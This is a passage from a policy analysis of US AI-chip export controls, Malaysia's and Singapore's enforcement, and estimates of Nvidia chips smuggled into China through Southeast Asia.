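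Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the rule and later to name the companies that import AI chips. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has refused conditions that would bar Chinese investment. These positions are compatible, at least for now, because the government leaves the matter to companies. An operator can drop a Chinese tenant as a business decision to keep its supply of chips, so the government gets most of the compliance without taking responsibility for the policy or passing a law against Chinese tenants, which would be a political act towards Beijing.

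That does not protect the data-centre industry, which has attracted nearly US$100 billion since 2021, AsiaOne reports. Banks have paused many financing deals, and Mustaffa says investors and lenders are reassessing risk across the sector. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the industry already faced questions over financing and returns, so the rule is not the only reason for caution.

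Lenders worry that the chips may not arrive, because a shipment now needs a licence, and that tenants may leave, because they are Chinese. A Malaysian-owned project with American customers faces only the first risk. An American-owned project built for Chinese demand can import its chips freely but may have nobody to rent them to. A Malaysian-owned project that relies on Chinese tenants faces both risks and will probably struggle most to borrow. Even before the rule, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, had called access to advanced chips a critical factor for data centres abroad.

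### Singapore, Beijing and the industry

Singapore has not changed its policy on unilateral controls, but the new licence puts it in a worse position than in 2025. Washington put Singapore on the list of risky destinations even though its prosecutors had shown that they would charge people who lied to server makers. Malaysia was also listed, despite having introduced its permit rule.

Beijing has long objected to American chip controls as an abuse of national security, and it can put pressure on companies that comply with them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped to carry out the measure could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. Beijing might make the same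 argument against a data centre that drops a Chinese tenant because of the November 2026 rule, which would matter most to an operator with other business in China. The ministry also told Malaysia in November 2025 that it had serious concerns about Malaysia's trade agreement with Washington, which included a promise to align with US export controls.

John Moolenaar welcomed the rule. He chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which had singled out Singapore in January 2025. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he says that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

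The chip industry has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues to raise. Some Nvidia resellers reportedly refuse to supply cloud providers that have any Chinese tenants. This goes further than the rule requires, since BIS allows rentals up to 12 million TPP without a licence. Their caution is understandable, because a reseller cannot easily measure how much of a customer's capacity Chinese tenants use across several linked sites, and a mistake could cost it far more than one lost sale.

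### Who has to make the rule work?

The legal duties fall on companies, as the table shows. Each company has to know something different.

| Situation | Who needs the licence | What the company must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | The exporter or reseller | Who the data centre's customers will be |
| Taking on such customers later | The owner or operator of the data centre, or another party making the transfer | Who ultimately owns each tenant, and who uses the chips through it |
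| Having served them since before 19 November 2026 | The data centre | The same, by 17 February 2027 |
| Sending chips to Singapore, Malaysia or the other three countries | The exporter or reseller | Whether the recipient is American-owned |

The duty to report a change of tenant suits data centres better than exporters, who know least about rentals because they lose sight of the chips after the sale. Data centres were already exposed to US law before the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) explains that an operator breaks US law by knowingly buying chips exported without the necessary licence, even if the operator is not American and the chips are already abroad.

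Using data centres to enforce rules is an older idea in AI policy. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to see which countries' companies ran them. American companies operated 48% of the projects, weighted by investment. The US government has direct power over those companies at home, but much less over a Malaysian operator, whose managers, bank accounts and records may all be in Malaysia.

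BIS can put pressure on such an operator mainly by threatening its supply of new chips. A company that plans to run data centres in Johor for 20 years will need new chips every few years, and BIS can cut it off by putting it on the Entity List, as it did with Speedmatrix. The threat should work well on large operators with lenders and other customers to consider. It has less effect on a small company that has already bought 1,000 servers, expects to earn its money back from one Chinese tenant and can close before it needs more. Such a company may even have more reason to hide the tenant, since renting openly on that scale now requires a licence that BIS might refuse.

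To catch that company, an investigator would need to know how many chips it has and who uses them. Washington will get some of this information for new shipments from licence applications and exporters' reports, including the importers' names, which Johari asked for. These documents will not cover chips that entered Malaysia before November 2026, and they do not show who logs in. To find that out, an investigator has to compare the tenants' contracts and payment records with network records, and only the Malaysian authorities can force a company in Johor to hand over all of these.

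The rule places no legal duty on host states, but BIS plans to monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and tougher licensing. The threat is vague because BIS does not explain in its summary how it would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that cannot detect it. Malaysia could plausibly claim to be the latter in 2026, when its trade minister admitted that he did not know who was importing the chips. That claim will be less convincing if Washington gives him the list and Malaysia still has no law requiring data centres to name their tenants.

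The rule can probably deter open rentals by well-known companies without much help from host states. Hidden rentals would be harder to deter without that help. If Alibaba leased 2,000 chips through two Malaysian intermediaries, the exporter might have no reason to suspect it, and the data centre's operator might know only the name on its own contract. Malaysian officials could trace the payments between the intermediaries, but they would need a legal reason, and breaking an American licensing rule is not an offence in Malaysia.

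## Is there evidence that less hardware now reaches China?

There is no good evidence that the 2025 measures have reduced the amount of AI hardware reaching China. The main estimates suggest that smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, and trade data for 2026 suggest that valuable servers were still moving through Southeast Asia after Malaysia introduced its permit rule. The measures could still have had a modest effect that went undetected, because nobody has published a reliable count for the months just before and after July 2025. By November 2026 restricted chips seemed to be getting scarcer in China, but Nvidia and the US government were also cutting off supply.

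### Estimates of smuggled chips

The best baseline is a June 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which came out a month before the permit rule. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illicitly in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used news reports to estimate how many sellers were active and how many chips each sold in a year, then extrapolated to unreported sales.

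They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though they warned that some listings were probably fake. Some of their supporting evidence came from Nvidia's Singapore billings, which are a poor guide to diversion.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

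Epoch estimated the size of the trade in two ways. First, it added up alleged diversions, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then scaled the result up, assuming that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method, based on the number of sellers in China and their sales, gave 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate gives more weight to the first method.

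The detection rate matters most to Epoch's estimate, and it is largely a guess. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of about 10% to 80%.

Epoch compares its total with a lower one from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count of China's AI chips. The figures are fairly close, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

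| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
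| SemiAnalysis | Not stated | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not stated |

Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is about two-thirds higher than for 2024 in number of chips and three times as high in computing power. Computing power rose more because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But the ranges for the two years overlap, and the annual figures cannot show what happened after July 2025. Epoch's quarterly figures would not reveal any effect of Malaysia's rule either, because Epoch gets them by dividing up the annual total according to assumptions about supply and the US ban on the H20.

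The highest of these figures comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, whose model tracks the production and destination of AI chips. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding the reduced versions Nvidia designed for that market. A follow-up, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), said that factories had consistently shipped more GPUs than known data centres outside China could account for.

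The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, or one kilowatt each. A server uses more than that per GPU. At about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million chips. At about 14 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s, a Blackwell model, it would run roughly 860,000. Epoch's figures imply that a B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the total would be between 1.2 million and 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

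SemiAnalysis's estimate is two to three times Epoch's median, though its lower end is within Epoch's range. The gap does not measure growth, because SemiAnalysis gives no period and may be counting most of 2026. It also gives no margin of error, and much of its data is private. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or unreported data centres.

### How large was the Singapore case?

Epoch's list of alleged diversions includes about 10,000 chips worth US$250 million for Aperia and 5,600 worth US$140 million for Li Ming, or about US$25,000 per chip. Together, the two entries come to about 15,600 chips worth US$390 million, the same dollar figure Singapore's prosecutors gave for their case.

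Based on the 917 servers in the November 2026 charges, the price may have been lower, at about US$109,000 per server. At that price, US$390 million would buy roughly 3,580 servers, or 28,600 chips if each server held eight. This estimate is probably too high, since servers this cheap may have held fewer or weaker chips.

| Compared with | 15,600 chips | 28,600 chips |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS median for 2024 (140,000 chips) | 11% | 20% |
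| Epoch median for 2024 (169,000 chips) | 9% | 17% |
| Epoch median through 2025 (660,000 H100-equivalents) | 2.4% | 4.3% |

The last row assumes that all the chips were H100s. All the percentages also assume that every server reached China, which nobody has shown. The alleged fraud ran from November 2023 to February 2025, so some of the servers should not be compared with 2024. Still, the case was large for its time. If the police shut down a network of this size and no one replaced it, the effect could have been noticeable in 2024. It would be much harder to see in 2025, when the estimated trade was larger.

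### What trade statistics can show

Malaysia's GPU imports rose sharply before the permit rule. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data that put them at US$6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with US$4.88 billion in all of 2024. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, so a rise was to be expected, but import figures do not show whether the chips stayed in the country.

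Researchers therefore compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch, Juniewicz found that China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports. The gap of US$3.2 billion is about eight times the value of the Singapore case. It covers both years together, so it does not show whether the permit rule had an effect.

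Such gaps can also have innocent explanations. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. They attribute this to China recording where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. Similarly, if a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.

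The evidence for 2026 is more worrying for the two governments. Nanos and colleagues identify at least US$11 billion of suspicious server trade that year. For Malaysia and Indonesia, they calculated an average shipment value of US$350,000 to US$450,000 per unit, far more than ordinary servers cost. The average rose steeply in 2026. That rise is hard to reconcile with a collapse of the trade after July 2025, though it does not prove that the number of servers rose, because newer AI servers cost more.

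Customs codes limit all of this work. The international heading for computers, 8471, covers everything from cheap laptops to AI servers, as Tom's Hardware notes of Taiwan's figures in *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Longer codes can separate servers from laptops, but they generally do not distinguish a server with eight H100s from one with none. Value per unit is a useful clue, though an average can hide a mix of very cheap and very expensive machines.

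The statistics also depend on what shippers declare. If a smuggler declares a server as spare parts, it will be missing from the server figures. Malaysia's recorded server exports could therefore fall after the permit rule only because dishonest exporters began mislabelling their servers. Goods in transit may not appear in a country's trade figures at all, and these analyses do not give separate figures for Singapore, where much of the relevant trade only passes through.

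### Seizures, prosecutions and other routes

Malaysian customs officers have caught suspicious shipments since the rule began. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The paperwork described them as computer components bound for another destination in Asia. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case in October, involving servers declared as electric components.

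Together, the two shipments were worth about 6% of the value involved in the Singapore case. The seizures show that Malaysia can stop some servers, but also that people were still trying to move them through the country about a year after the permit rule was introduced. The number of shipments that got through is unknown, so the seizures could reflect either better enforcement or more smuggling.

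American prosecutions provide little evidence about the period after July 2025. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork allegedly moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. In one case, US prosecutors accused the operators of the Californian company ALX Solutions of sending goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged conduct ran until July 2025, so it overlapped with Singapore's first charges but hardly with Malaysia's rule. Cases often take a year or more to become public, so shipments from 2026 may not appear in an indictment until 2027 or later.

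There is some evidence of other routes, but most are not new. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth US$13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) reports shipments through Vietnam in July and October 2024. Smugglers were also reportedly using Japan and Indonesia before Singapore or Malaysia acted. Indonesia's expensive servers in 2026 could mean that some trade moved there from Malaysia, but Malaysia's average price was also high, so traders had not abandoned Malaysia.

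Sellers still offer servers from Malaysia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, describes a Chinese reseller that offered to ship advanced Nvidia servers from Malaysia to Russia. An offer is weaker evidence than a delivery, since the seller may not have had the servers.

The US licensing rule of November 2026 named five countries as diversion risks. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the US government did not publish its evidence for each country. The list shows where Washington is worried about diversion, and perhaps where it expects smugglers to go next, but not how much hardware moved.

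Nanos and colleagues think the largest source of restricted chips is re-exports from the United States. If they are right, even perfect enforcement in Singapore and Malaysia would leave much of the trade in place, because it would stop these re-exports only if they passed through either country.

### Nvidia's position and its critics

Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* recounts a July 2025 Financial Times report that more than US$1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China in three months. Nvidia had long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, it also called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition", because it supports only authorised products. The Financial Times found no evidence that Nvidia knew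 of or took part in the sales.

The claim that there is no evidence of diversion is no longer tenable. Epoch's list includes 1,776 H100s in the US case against Hao Global that are believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal. Nvidia is right that a company running thousands of chips needs replacement parts and technical help, but this only makes smuggled chips less attractive.

Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but that Nvidia's inspections had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or at another site, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

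*The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed* (Zitron, 2026) cites a claim by Culper Research that smuggling may account for more than US$43 billion, or over 20%, of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Culper is a short seller, which profits if a company's share price falls. Its figure looks very high for a single year, since Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 would be worth about US$16.5 billion at US$25,000 per H100-equivalent.

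SemiAnalysis instead accuses Nvidia of knowing that Chinese AI companies use its Blackwell chips. That could be true without any smuggling, since Chinese companies could rent the chips abroad. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of the chips in Chinese models, but a model trained in Johor could carry the same traces as one trained in Shanghai.

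### What else could cause a fall?

Black-market prices suggest that chips are scarce in China. In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more there than legal ones did in the United States, according to Grunewald and Fist. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that by November 2026 the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a newer Blackwell model, had risen to as much as US$2.8 million. High prices can mean that fewer chips are arriving or that more people want them.

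Even if shipments did fall, the actions of Singapore and Malaysia might explain little of the drop, because US licensing also changes the demand for smuggled chips. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies lost a legal alternative and had more reason to buy on the black market. In January 2026, Washington reopened a path for sales of the stronger H200. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes this change as part of a set of mixed signals. If Chinese companies can buy enough H200s legally, some will stop buying from smugglers.

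Beijing's decisions can also affect demand for smuggled chips. After the United States began allowing H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip. Epoch found that the American decision seemed to reduce black-market demand at first, but could not tell whether demand recovered when legal sales did not resume. Chinese import limits could push companies back to smugglers, or towards domestic chips if the government also enforced the limits against smuggled hardware.

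China's supply of domestic chips is growing from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks advanced memory. But Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips was also small, at about 3% of the world's stock, so a moderate increase in Huawei's output could replace a noticeable share of the illicit trade, at least for companies willing to adapt their software.

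Any fall in the hardware reaching China since November 2026 will be especially hard to attribute to any one cause. Besides the new US rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, which could temporarily give smugglers more to buy even as new shipments stop.

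A fairer test of Malaysia's permit rule would look at July 2025 to October 2026, before the American rule took effect, and compare Malaysia with Indonesia and Thailand, which faced much the same US policy. If suspicious shipments fell only through Malaysia, with no matching rise elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the rule had worked. For Singapore, researchers would need to know whether resellers became more truthful with suppliers after the arrests, and trade statistics cannot show that.
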